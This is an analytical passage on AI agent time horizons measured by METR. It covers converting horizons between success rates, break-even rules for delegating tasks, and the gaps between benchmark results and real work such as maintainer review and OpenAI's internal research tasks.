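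The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker than it looks from those numbers. When Zhao used only the version 1.1 tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models had an interval below one. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Calling the result a rising hazard treats a 60-minute task as a longer version of a 30-minute task, but difficulty may instead grow faster than the time a task takes a person. Zhao notes that separating these explanations would require observing the same task at several lengths, which METR's data do not allow.

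Two preprints from October 2026 also consider repeated runs. According to Zhao, Mahendrakar argues that the constant-hazard and logistic accounts describe different levels of the same data, and recommends publishing the spread of success rates across individual tasks. The preprint's title states that which account is right hardly affects the 50% trend but affects every forecast at high reliability. Merlet Echavarría calculated the task length at which there is a 50% chance that all four runs succeed. On average, it was 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon on version 1.0 and 2.4 times shorter on version 1.1.

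That reduction is surprisingly small. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard and the runs independent, a 50% chance of four successes in a row would require an 84% success rate on each run, and the horizon would be almost seven times shorter at the typical logistic slope. Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the horizon shrinks by much less than R for someone who needs an agent to repeat a task it has already done, but by the full amount for someone who sends it new tasks.

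### A typical task or a random one

An 80% horizon can mean two things when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, calls these the typical horizon and the marginal horizon. The typical horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks of that length. The two are equal at 50%. At 80%, unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones can raise it, so the marginal horizon is shorter.

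Moss found that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss put the typical 80% horizon at 21 minutes and the marginal one at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

The marginal horizon matters to someone who delegates whatever work comes in. METR's 80% horizons are already close to marginal, so they don't need a further large cut. Kwa and Barry pointed out in reply that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, hard and easy together, and Moss accepted that the original post was wrong to call METR's figures typical. Barry's own model also calculates marginal horizons, and its 80% figures were about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. Moss likewise expected a better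 treatment of human times to narrow the gap.

### The 80 percent figure is not a second measurement

METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same two-parameter curve, so results on tasks of any length can move either one. If a model gets better at eight-hour tasks and at nothing else, the fitted curve becomes flatter. The 50% horizon gets longer, but the 80% horizon can get shorter even though the model has improved.

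Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, called the 80% horizon an afterthought and recommended a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one. METR's suite was too small to support more than a couple of extra parameters. Two horizons from the same fitted curve shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence about a model, and an unusual ratio between them may only mean that the curve fits badly.

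Local regression is a partial check because it estimates success at each length mainly from tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, Barry's local regression gave an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes before any noise correction, and the logistic gave about 70 minutes. A logistic with one slope for all models gave about 96 minutes. The model's 80% horizon is therefore somewhere around one to one and a half hours, and the extreme ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons probably comes in large part from an inflated 50% horizon.

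### What it would take to measure a 99 percent horizon

Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, ranging in length from about a second to 30 hours. That range covers five factors of ten, so even one band per factor of ten would require about 1,500 tasks.

Showing that a model succeeds more than 99% of the time takes hundreds of tasks. A model with a true success rate of 99% has only a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks without a failure, so a perfect score on 300 tasks is good evidence that the true rate is above 99%. A perfect score on 30 tasks isn't good evidence of this, because a model with a 95% success rate would achieve it about one time in five. Running the same 30 tasks ten times each would help very little, since repeated runs of a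 task usually end the same way. The tasks also have to be diverse, or the benchmark may leave out a kind of task that the model fails in real use.

The other requirement is that far fewer than 1% of the tasks are broken or wrongly scored. If 2% are impossible to pass, even a perfect model scores 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every model is zero. When METR reviewed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's failures, it found seven faulty or ambiguous tasks in a suite of about 170, or about 4%.

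Another reason METR gives for not reporting 99% horizons is that they would require very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time people on. If R is 200, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of under four minutes. People also fail some tasks that short. Barry cites research suggesting that they fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks.

Until such a benchmark exists, a 99% horizon is an extrapolation from results at much lower success rates. Anyone who quotes one should name the curve used to extrapolate and give a range, since a factor of 70 and a factor of more than 1,000 are both compatible with METR's measurements.

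### Checking a guess: from 60 to 80 percent

Some conversions start from a success rate other than 50%. The AI 2027 authors guessed that raising the requirement from 60% to 80% shortens the horizon by a factor of 3.5. The logistic curve gives

(odds at 80% ÷ odds at 60%)^(1/β) = (4 ÷ 1.5)^(1/0.87) ≈ 3.1

With a constant hazard, the ratio of the 60 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon is ln 0.6 ÷ ln 0.8, or 2.3. A Weibull curve with k at 0.6 gives 4.0. The guess of 3.5 is within this range and slightly above the logistic value of 3.1. On a logistic curve, it corresponds to a 50-to-80 ratio of 5.9, close to what Zhao's slopes imply for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. If horizons double every four months, the difference between 3.5 and 3.1 equals about three weeks of progress, so the guess is reasonable.

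Applying the 3.5 to a 50% horizon would be a more serious mistake. Going from 50% to 60% shortens the horizon by a factor of 1.6, and going from 60% to 80% shortens it by a further 3.1, so the total reduction is a factor of about five.

### Whether the trend is the same at every success rate

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days. METR concludes on its results page that horizons at higher success rates probably follow a similar trend. If so, R stays constant, and a stricter reliability requirement only delays the date at which models reach a given task length.

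The 50% and 80% horizons have similar doubling times, which is evidence that slopes did not change much between 2019 and early 2025, but very weak evidence about the 99% horizon. Both trends come from the same two-parameter curves, which produce the same doubling time at every success rate if the slope is constant. A separate problem that causes 1% of runs to fail regardless of task length could persist for years without affecting either trend.

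More recent models raise some doubt about whether even the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon. In Zhao's fits, the 50% horizon grew 3.5 times between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon grew only 1.7 times. Much of that difference is probably due to the flattening that affects models near the end of the suite. Barry and Nguyen and Fithian found that one slope shared by all models generally predicts unseen tasks better than METR's separate slopes, but a shared slope can't show whether the two horizons grow at different rates, because it assumes they don't.

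Indirect evidence from outside METR's suite suggests slower progress in reliability. *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability* describes 500 benchmark runs on general-assistant and customer-service tasks, in which the researchers repeated each task five times with reworded instructions and introduced faults into the tools. Accuracy rose substantially over 18 months, but reliability rose only modestly. However, reliability here covers consistency, robustness to faults and how well an agent's confidence matches its results, so it can lag without any change in the ratio between horizons at different success rates. Naam argues that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. That comparison changes the tasks as well as the success rate. A fair test would compare the growth of 50% and 80%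 horizons on the same internal tasks.

It is reasonable to assume that the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon. With a four-month doubling time, the typical ratio of five between them amounts to a delay of about nine months. At the same doubling time, the delay for the 99% horizon is about two years under constant hazard, two and a half under the logistic, and nearly three and a half under a Weibull curve with k at 0.6. Ord's original estimate used the same constant-hazard rule but came to about four years because horizons were then doubling every seven months.

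## Choosing the success rate that a use requires

Converting a horizon to a stricter success rate takes only arithmetic once someone has chosen the rate. The right choice depends mainly on how much effort it takes to find a failure and what happens if nobody finds it.

### Success across tasks and success on one task

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of solving a particular task can be much higher or lower. Among METR's tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always solves about a third, always fails about a third and sometimes solves the rest, so retries can help only with that last group.

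Suppose that each attempt at a task in the varying third has an even chance of success. With k attempts, the overall success rate is

1/3 + 1/3 × (1 − 0.5^k)

This can never exceed two thirds. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance, the rate would approach 100%.

| Attempts | GPT-5's mixture of tasks | Independent attempts at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 75% |
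| 3 | 63% | 88% |
| 4 | 65% | 94% |

Three retries after a failed first attempt therefore add about 15 percentage points, compared with 44 if the attempts were independent.

Each failure is also evidence that the model can't do the task. Two thirds of the tasks that GPT-5 fails on the first attempt are ones it always fails, so a second attempt succeeds only 1 time in 6. The chance falls to 1 in 10 after two failures and 1 in 18 after three.

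Successes are informative in the same way. If the model has solved a task once, it has a five in six chance of solving it again, and after three successes in a row the chance is 17 in 18. Someone with a recurring task can therefore get much better than 50% reliability from a model at its 50% horizon by testing it on that task first. Someone with a stream of new tasks can't do this, although an experienced user may recognise in advance some of the tasks that the model always fails. Screening out all of these tasks, which make up a third of the total for GPT-5, would raise its success rate on the rest to 75%.

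"Always" is a loose term here, because METR usually runs each task only six times. A model with a 90% chance of success on a task would pass all six runs 53% of the time.

### A rule for delegating

Kwa and colleagues point out that an agent is competitive on real work only if using it costs less than having the usual person do the job, with the reviewer's time included. To turn this into a rule, suppose that a person eventually redoes every task the agent fails. Delegating then pays when

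p × H > A + V + (1 − p) × m × L

Here p is the agent's success rate, H is the cost of a person doing the task, A is the cost of running the agent, and V is the cost of checking the result. The checker misses a share m of failures, and each missed failure does damage worth L before someone finds it. The left side is the expected saving. The break-even success rate is

p = (A + V + mL) ÷ (H + mL)

Two hypothetical tasks would each take a person two hours. One is to write a script that converts data files, which the user can check against known records. The other is to change a billing system, where a mistake may go unnoticed until customers receive the wrong invoices. The illustrative figures below are based on labour at $150 an hour, close to the $143.61 that Kwa and colleagues derived from a Google engineer's salary, and an agent at a tenth of the human cost. In Kwa and colleagues' data,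 more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of the human cost.

| | Data script | Billing change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person does the task (H) | $300 | $300 |
| Running the agent (A) | $30 | $30 |
| Checking the result (V) | $25 (10 minutes) | $150 (1 hour) |
| Share of failures missed (m) | 5% | 20% |
| Damage from a missed failure (L) | $200 | $5,000 |
| Break-even success rate | 21% | 91% |

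An agent that succeeds half the time saves an average of $90 on each data script and loses an average of $530 on each billing change. Even retrying the script isn't worthwhile if the tasks are like GPT-5's, because a retry costs another $55 and has a one-in-six chance of saving $300, which is worth $50 on average.

The billing change's break-even success rate is high mostly because the checker misses some failures. The rate would fall to 60% if an hour of checking caught every failure, and rise to 98% if each missed failure did $25,000 of damage. Improving the check may therefore be more worthwhile than waiting for a better model.

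On the logistic curve, the 21% horizon is more than four times the 50% horizon, and the 91% horizon is about a fourteenth of it. If all the costs grew in proportion to task length, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon could take on data scripts of up to about nine hours and billing changes of up to eight or nine minutes. The limit for billing changes is too generous, because a bad change that took ten minutes to write can do as much damage as one that took two hours. The shorter change therefore saves less labour for the same risk and needs a higher success rate.

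H should be the cost of whoever would otherwise do the work. In Kwa and colleagues' test on METR's own code, one issue took a maintainer five minutes to fix and a contractor 81 minutes. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to score a submitted fix, and contractors took about eight. Even if the agent were free and every failure were caught, a maintainer would need a 70% success rate to break even on that issue, while a contractor would need 10%. The maintainer's true figure is probably lower, because easy issues were quicker to score than the average. But contractors would probably miss more of the failures, since their scores had a correlation of only 50–60%, against 88–91% for maintainers.

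Agents are also no longer always cheap to run. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, median daily spending on coding agents among OpenAI's researchers reached $2,400 in October 2026, and the 90th percentile reached $23,000. At $150 an hour, $2,400 would pay for 16 hours of human work. The article also says that work which looks finished can need substantial correction, so a user who estimates p from how often an agent reports success will overestimate it.

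A team should also use the success rate for the kind of work it is considering delegating. Between August and October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. A team with a break-even rate of 50% would delegate the communication and analytical tasks and do the infrastructure work itself.

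### The dispute over 50 percent

In May 2026, after METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, some commentators worried that the model had "broken" the time-horizon chart. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that this was true only at an arbitrary 50% success rate. Requiring 80% success would leave plenty of room for improvement on the same tasks, and requiring 95% would leave more. Marcus considers unreliability the central problem with generative AI, and argues that a chart of 50% success doesn't address it. Nobody knows whether progress at 95% or 99% success follows the same curve, because there is no data at those rates.

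Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original paper, agrees with part of this. Kwa wrote for METR in January 2026 that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks. Tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating. The billing change needs that success rate once a missed failure costs about $25,000.

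Kwa also warned that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work automated. An agent that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. In the delegation rule, H, V and m can all change as p rises. To address this, Kwa proposed using screen recordings or code editor logs to measure how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves when they work with an agent.

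Adams, writing on LessWrong, wants METR to test for 99.9% success by giving models many very short tasks. Adams compares AI research to self-driving cars, where each component works well enough alone but the whole system isn't robust. If one bad step ruins the result, a chain of 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time will succeed only 37% of the time, compared with 90% at 99.9% per step. But an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can succeed with less reliable steps, which is one reason to test long tasks directly instead of calculating the success rate from short ones.

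The best argument for using a 50% success rate is that evaluators can measure horizons at that rate, which they can't yet do at 95% or 98%. A few of METR's tasks are faulty, so some of the room for improvement that Marcus sees at 95% may not exist. The 50% horizon is also adequate for tracking progress. Kwa considers the slope of the long-run trend more important than any particular model's horizon.

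Many users also have low break-even rates. A reader who commented on Marcus's post argued that a system with 50% success is transformative for a researcher who reviews every result and throws away the bad ones, but a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to customers. OpenAI's researchers seem to be in a similar position to the researcher in this example. They spend heavily on agents that still fail about half of two-to-four-hour tasks, although that spending doesn't prove the agents are worth the money.

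Marcus is right that the 50% horizon is a poor guide to unsupervised use. But 80% would be no better as a universal standard, because it is too strict for the data script and too lenient for the billing change. A strict standard also excludes a lot of useful work. Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

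### Why the AI 2027 authors chose 80 percent

Lifland and Jurkovic needed a success rate for their forecast of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task that a leading AI company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. They had to decide how often such a system would succeed on METR-style tasks.

A system can be as good as the company's engineers without succeeding nearly every time. Under Lifland and Jurkovic's definition, a success has to be at least as fast and as cheap as the human work. The engineers themselves would score somewhat below 50% by that standard, because METR sets a task's length to the geometric mean of the successful human times.

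Suppose eight equally skilled people try a task. Four of them fail, and the others finish in 1, 1.5, 3 and 4 hours. The geometric mean of those four times is about two hours, so METR would record the task as two hours long. Only two of the eight finished within two hours, a success rate of 25%.

The rate could be below 50% even if everyone eventually succeeded. If completion times follow a lognormal distribution, a common pattern with a long tail of slow attempts, their geometric mean equals the median, so half the attempts finish within it. Lifland and Jurkovic suspect that repeated attempts by people of similar ability would have a shorter tail. The geometric mean would then be less than the median, so fewer than half the attempts would finish within it.

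An AI system with the same average score could be a much worse replacement for the engineers. A person who misses the time limit can often finish with more time. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that an early-2025 AI system with a 40% success rate would reach only 45–50% with ten times as long, because its failures come from things it can't do at all. GPT-5's results are consistent with this, since four attempts at each task would raise its success rate to only 65%. A company can't replace all its programmers with a system that has such gaps, however well it does on other tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic thought the required success rate might be above 90% for systems as uneven as those of 2025.

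They chose 80% because they expected a superhuman coder to be much more well-rounded, with strong planning and error correction. They also noted that METR already published 80% horizons. The figure is therefore a judgement between "below 50%" and "above 90%", made partly for convenience. They left uncertainty about it out of their model, reasoning that a change in the required success rate could equally be expressed as a change in the required horizon. On the logistic curve, requiring 90% instead of 80% shortens a measured horizon by a factor of about 2.6. If horizons double every four months, that would delay the milestone by five to six months, which is small compared with their uncertainty about the required horizon.

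### The human baseliners' own horizon

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the people who had attempted METR's tasks. It was about an hour and a half, although one might expect about eight hours, since METR paid them for up to eight hours per task.

Kwa and colleagues think that this figure is artificially low. The payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Others lacked the right expertise, or stopped for unclear reasons, possibly boredom. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a person given eight hours has an eight-hour horizon. Jurkovic inferred from it that AI might outperform people at many coding tasks once its own horizon reached 90 minutes.

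*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AI systems with these people directly, by finding the task length at which their success curves cross. If a system has horizon h and slope β, and people have horizon H and slope B, the curves cross at the length t where

log₂ t = (β log₂ h − B log₂ H) ÷ (β − B)

The human curve has a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and a slope of 0.38 per doubling of task length, flatter than the typical 0.6 for AI systems. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes, with a slope of about 0.56. The two curves cross at about four and a half hours, where both succeeded a little more than a third of the time. GPT-5 was more reliable than METR's baseliners on tasks shorter than that and less reliable on longer ones.

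This comparison is very sensitive to the slopes. For Claude Opus 4.5, with a slope of 0.40, the crossing point is 444 billion minutes, which the post warns against taking literally. That slope came from METR's old fitting procedure, which made curves too flat. Zhao fitted a slope of about 0.69 for the same model, which would put the crossing at around 18 hours if the human curve and the model's 50% horizon stayed the same.

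The human data matter just as much. The fitted curve implies that people succeed on 22% of 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people would succeed on 50% of them, Opus 4.5's crossing point falls to 36 minutes. The same measurements of Opus 4.5 could therefore mean that it beats people at every practical task length, or only on tasks of about half an hour or less.

The baseliners' curve also suggests that their results understate what professionals normally achieve. It implies an 80% horizon of only about eight minutes, and few employers would accept an engineer who failed one in five eight-minute tasks. An AI system could surpass METR's baseliners, who worked without context and under a poor incentive scheme, and still be well behind a company's own staff.

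The billing example assumed that the person always got the change right, but people make mistakes. If they make undetected errors at a rate e, with the same damage L, the delegation rule should use H + eL in place of H. With an error rate of 2%, the break-even success rate for the billing change falls from 91% to 84%.

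## Adjusting for work that is harder than the test tasks

METR's success curve predicts success on METR's tasks, but a break-even success rate applies to the tasks a user wants to delegate. Dividing the horizon on METR's tasks by a factor C gives the horizon on real work at the same success rate. The evidence supports values of C from about 1 to 100, depending on the work.

### What METR's tasks leave out

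Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls METR's tasks contrived, and argues that people can learn almost nothing from them about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. Part of the case rests on differences from real work that Kwa and colleagues listed themselves:

- A program scores every task, so solutions must fit a fixed format and few tasks call for value judgements.
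- No task involves working with other agents or competing against them.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Few tasks punish mistakes.

Kwa and colleagues combined 16 such features into a messiness score, giving each task one point for every feature it had. Other features include an environment that changes while the agent works and a task that gives the agent no way to check its answer. The HCAST and RE-Bench tasks averaged 3.2 points, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

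For each extra point of messiness, success rates were about eight percentage points lower than task length alone predicted. At the typical slope of 0.6 per doubling, a fall from 50% to 42% shortens the horizon by a factor of 1.45. Three extra points lower success to 26% and shorten the horizon by a factor of a little over three. The rule breaks down for something like a research paper, because six or seven extra points would reduce a 50% success rate to about zero. METR's suite had no tasks that messy, so any adjustment for them is a guess.

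Models improved at a similar pace on the messier and the cleaner tasks, so Witkin's conclusion seems too strong. Results on clean tasks can overstate how well models do real work and still show how fast they are improving.

Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 if every human time were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from each other. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The objection is therefore a much better reason to distrust a horizon stated in hours than to distrust the trend.

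### Familiarity with the codebase

METR measures its horizons by how long tasks take newcomers. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so an analyst has to divide a horizon by that factor to compare it with jobs measured in staff time.

The context adjustment mostly converts between contractor time and maintainer time. An agent and a contractor both start without the maintainers' knowledge, so a job that would take a contractor 12 hours is about as hard for the agent as a 12-hour test task. If a manager has already estimated how long a freelancer would need, the context factor is 1, and dividing by ten would count the missing knowledge twice.

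The range comes from a handful of small issues, and the factor may be quite different for long projects. A contractor took 81 minutes on the issue that took a maintainer five, or about 16 times as long. If the extra 76 minutes all went on learning the codebase, the same delay would add only 16% to a job that takes a maintainer eight hours. But familiarity also speeds up the rest of the work, so the true factor for an eight-hour job is probably between 1.16 and 16.

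### Solutions that pass the tests but fail review

Automatic tests check whether code works. Maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else intact. Holistic grading means judging all of this together.

METR first compared the two kinds of grading in 2025, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from open-source projects. The model's solutions passed the tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers found none that a project could have merged (added to its code) without changes. The tasks were large, with human-written solutions changing more than 500 lines of code on average.

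METR (2026) repeated the comparison in March on a larger scale and with easier tasks, whose human solutions averaged about 17 lines. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written solutions from five models, covering 95 issues. METR also gave them 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged. The maintainers knew that some submissions were human-written, but not which ones, and they accepted only 68% of the human solutions. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68.

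Even after that correction, the acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Some rejections were about style, but maintainers also found solutions that broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem.

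METR then fitted success curves to both sets of results:

| Model | 50% horizon, automatic tests | 50% horizon, maintainers' decisions | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 to 7 |

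The ratios vary so much partly because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so the fitted curves extend well beyond the data. The average success rates give a steadier estimate. The five models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues, and a 24-point drop brings that to 32%. At the typical slope, this shortens the horizon by a factor of 3.2. Without the correction for strict maintainers, the gap is 35 points and the factor is about six.

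METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of passing review. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would revise the work after comments, and better prompts might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers were also lenient about missing tests, which METR asked them to ignore. A factor of about three therefore suits a user who accepts or rejects the agent's first submission. A user who sends work back for revision should use a smaller factor and include the extra reviewing time in the time spent checking. If the elicitation boost E already includes a prompt about the project's conventions, the grading factor should come from solutions written with that prompt.

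### Kinds of work outside software

METR's follow-up work on other domains found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons in visual computer use (operating programs by looking at the screen) were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a four-hour horizon in software would therefore have a horizon of about two and a half to six minutes in visual computer use. Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, attributed this gap to weaknesses such as poor perception. Kwa also estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes.

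In some domains, the conversion may not work at all. Kwa cites OpenAI's results on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs. A job's price should roughly follow the hours it takes, but price did not correlate with the model's success rate, and Kwa did not know why. If success doesn't fall as jobs get longer, there is no task length at which it crosses 50%.

Differences can be large even within one company's research. OpenAI's agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing inference code. If the tasks were equally long, that gap would correspond to a 16-fold difference in horizon at the typical slope. A single C for "AI research" hides more variation than the three factors from the earlier sections usually contribute.

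### METR's November 2026 tasks

Public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on the harder tasks with checkable answers that Kinniment and colleagues added. Horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

Results were weaker where the work called for judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. However, Kinniment and colleagues did find that models have improved on this kind of hard-to-score work.

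The way developers train models helps explain the difference. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, which is easy when a program can check a mathematical answer or run code. It is much harder to reward a good choice of research direction, which may take months to recognise. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that the weak results on open-ended tasks were unsurprising, and welcomed METR's move toward more creative evaluations.

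These results don't give a value of C for judgement. If no design is useful, the success rate is zero, and a success curve can't be used to estimate a horizon from that. But the results do show that the 27-hour figure should not be applied to a 27-hour task such as designing an evaluation, even though both kinds of task are part of AI research.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Using records of agents at work avoids having to choose realistic test tasks. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours and 35% of those of four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March.

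Two rates per month are just enough for a rough success curve. The calculation below places each group of tasks at the logarithmic midpoint of its range, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon, slope fitted to each month | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon, slope fitted to each month | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
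| 50% horizon, slope fixed at 0.6 per doubling | 40 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 80% horizon, slope fixed at 0.6 per doubling | 8 minutes | 31 minutes |

The two methods give nearly the same 50% horizon in October, but their 80% horizons, which are far shorter than any of these tasks, differ by a factor of two.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the 80% horizon to argue that popular charts of AI progress are badly misleading. Naam estimates this horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's research tasks, and reads a horizon of about nine minutes from a similar chart, covering a single period, that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

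Naam compares these figures with horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming that horizons double every five index points. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, which implies benchmark horizons of about nine and six hours. According to Naam, the original AI 2027 scenario overestimates the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

### Testing the 33-fold gap

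Much of the gap may come from comparing different people's hours. OpenAI estimated how much human work each task would require. If it had its own researchers in mind, the internal horizon is in insiders' time, while the benchmark horizon is in newcomers' time. Dividing the 33-fold gap by METR's range of 5 to 18 leaves a factor of between two and seven. Naam acknowledges that experts may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, but replies that the gap is much larger than tenfold. That is true, but a tenfold adjustment would leave only a factor of about three or four to explain.

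The benchmark side of the comparison is an extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon that Naam reports from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. OpenAI's researchers had newer models in October, so 15 is probably too low for a like-for-like comparison, but the rest of the 33-fold difference depends on the rule of five index points per doubling.

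Using an 80% success threshold also widens the gap. Kinniment and colleagues' 27 hours is a 50% horizon, and OpenAI's success rates imply a 50% horizon of 2.2 to 2.5 hours. The ratio between them is 11 or 12, about a third of Naam's. It still compares different models and tasks, so it isn't a clean measurement of C, but it is well within the range that familiarity alone could explain.

Several faults in workplace data shorten an 80% horizon more than a 50% one. Errors in the estimated task lengths flatten the curve, as they do on METR's suite. Researchers also sometimes give an agent an ambiguous or impossible task. If 10% of tasks are impossible, the agent must succeed on 89% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. At the typical slope, the impossible tasks shorten its 80% horizon by a factor of 2.2 and its 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.3. Naam's 16-minute figure for OpenAI already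 allows for such tasks, but the nine-minute figure for Google appears to be unadjusted.

If OpenAI's estimates count work as successful even when it later needs substantial correction, the true horizons are shorter than those in the table, and Naam's gap is too small.

The agents also worked only on tasks that someone chose to give them. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. For example, if monitoring tasks, with 79% success, grew from a fifth to two fifths of the total, and agents succeeded on 25% of the rest, overall success would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the model.

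Delegation habits changed a great deal. Infobae reports that by October each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Researchers may have handed over more routine work, which would exaggerate the models' progress, or harder and vaguer work, which would hide some of it. Giving the March and October models the same tasks would separate these effects.

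OpenAI's descriptions of its agents are hard to compare with these rates. In September it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The rough October curves imply that agents would succeed at a 24-hour task between one time in eight and one time in six. Both can be true, because the definition sets no success rate and covers only well-defined work under human direction.

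Naam is right that a benchmark horizon in hours is a poor guide to which tasks a company can give an agent unsupervised. But 33 and 41 are poor general values for C. A factor of about ten at 50% success fits the evidence better for research tasks timed by the people who normally do them. The required success rate then calls for a further adjustment.

Multiplying all the separate differences to get C would also be a mistake, because they overlap. For example, a maintainer who rejects code for ignoring the project's conventions is responding both to the agent's lack of context and to something the tests didn't check. Multiplying 5 to 18 for familiarity by three for review and another three for messiness gives a factor of 45 to 162, several times the gap of 11 or 12 in OpenAI's data. An overall comparison on real tasks is more useful than this product.

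### Software tasks that are easy to check

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the opposite case to Naam's and estimates much longer horizons for software tasks whose results are easy to check. Horizons should be longer for these tasks because an agent that can test its own work can find and fix its mistakes, so an early error needn't ruin a long task. Developers can also train models on large numbers of such tasks.

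Greenblatt and Naam can both be right about the same model, because they describe different work. Rewriting a program to pass an existing set of tests resembles METR's tasks and may be even easier to check than some of them, so a C of 1 is reasonable there, and it could be lower. There is no comparable set of tests for deciding which experiment to run next.

Ease of checking affects the conversion in two ways. It makes the agent more likely to succeed, which lowers C, and it makes failures easier for the user to catch, which lowers the required success rate and therefore R. These effects are separate, so an analyst can apply both. However, it is an error to use the long horizon and low required success rate of easily checked tasks to predict performance on work that is hard to check.

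A passing test can also make a task seem easier to check than it is. All the solutions in METR's merge study had passed tests written for the specific issue, but maintainers still rejected about half of them. A task counts as easy to check only if the test covers everything the user cares about.

### When a constant factor works

Using one value of C for future models assumes that horizons on test tasks and on real work grow at the same rate. If they don't, the gap changes:

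C after T months = C today × 2^(T/D − T/D′)

Here D is the doubling time on test tasks and D′ is the doubling time on real work. When the two are equal, the exponent is zero and C stays constant, so the horizon on real work lags the horizon on test tasks by D × log₂ C. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 11 is a lag of about a year, and Naam's factor of 33 is a lag of only a year and a half.

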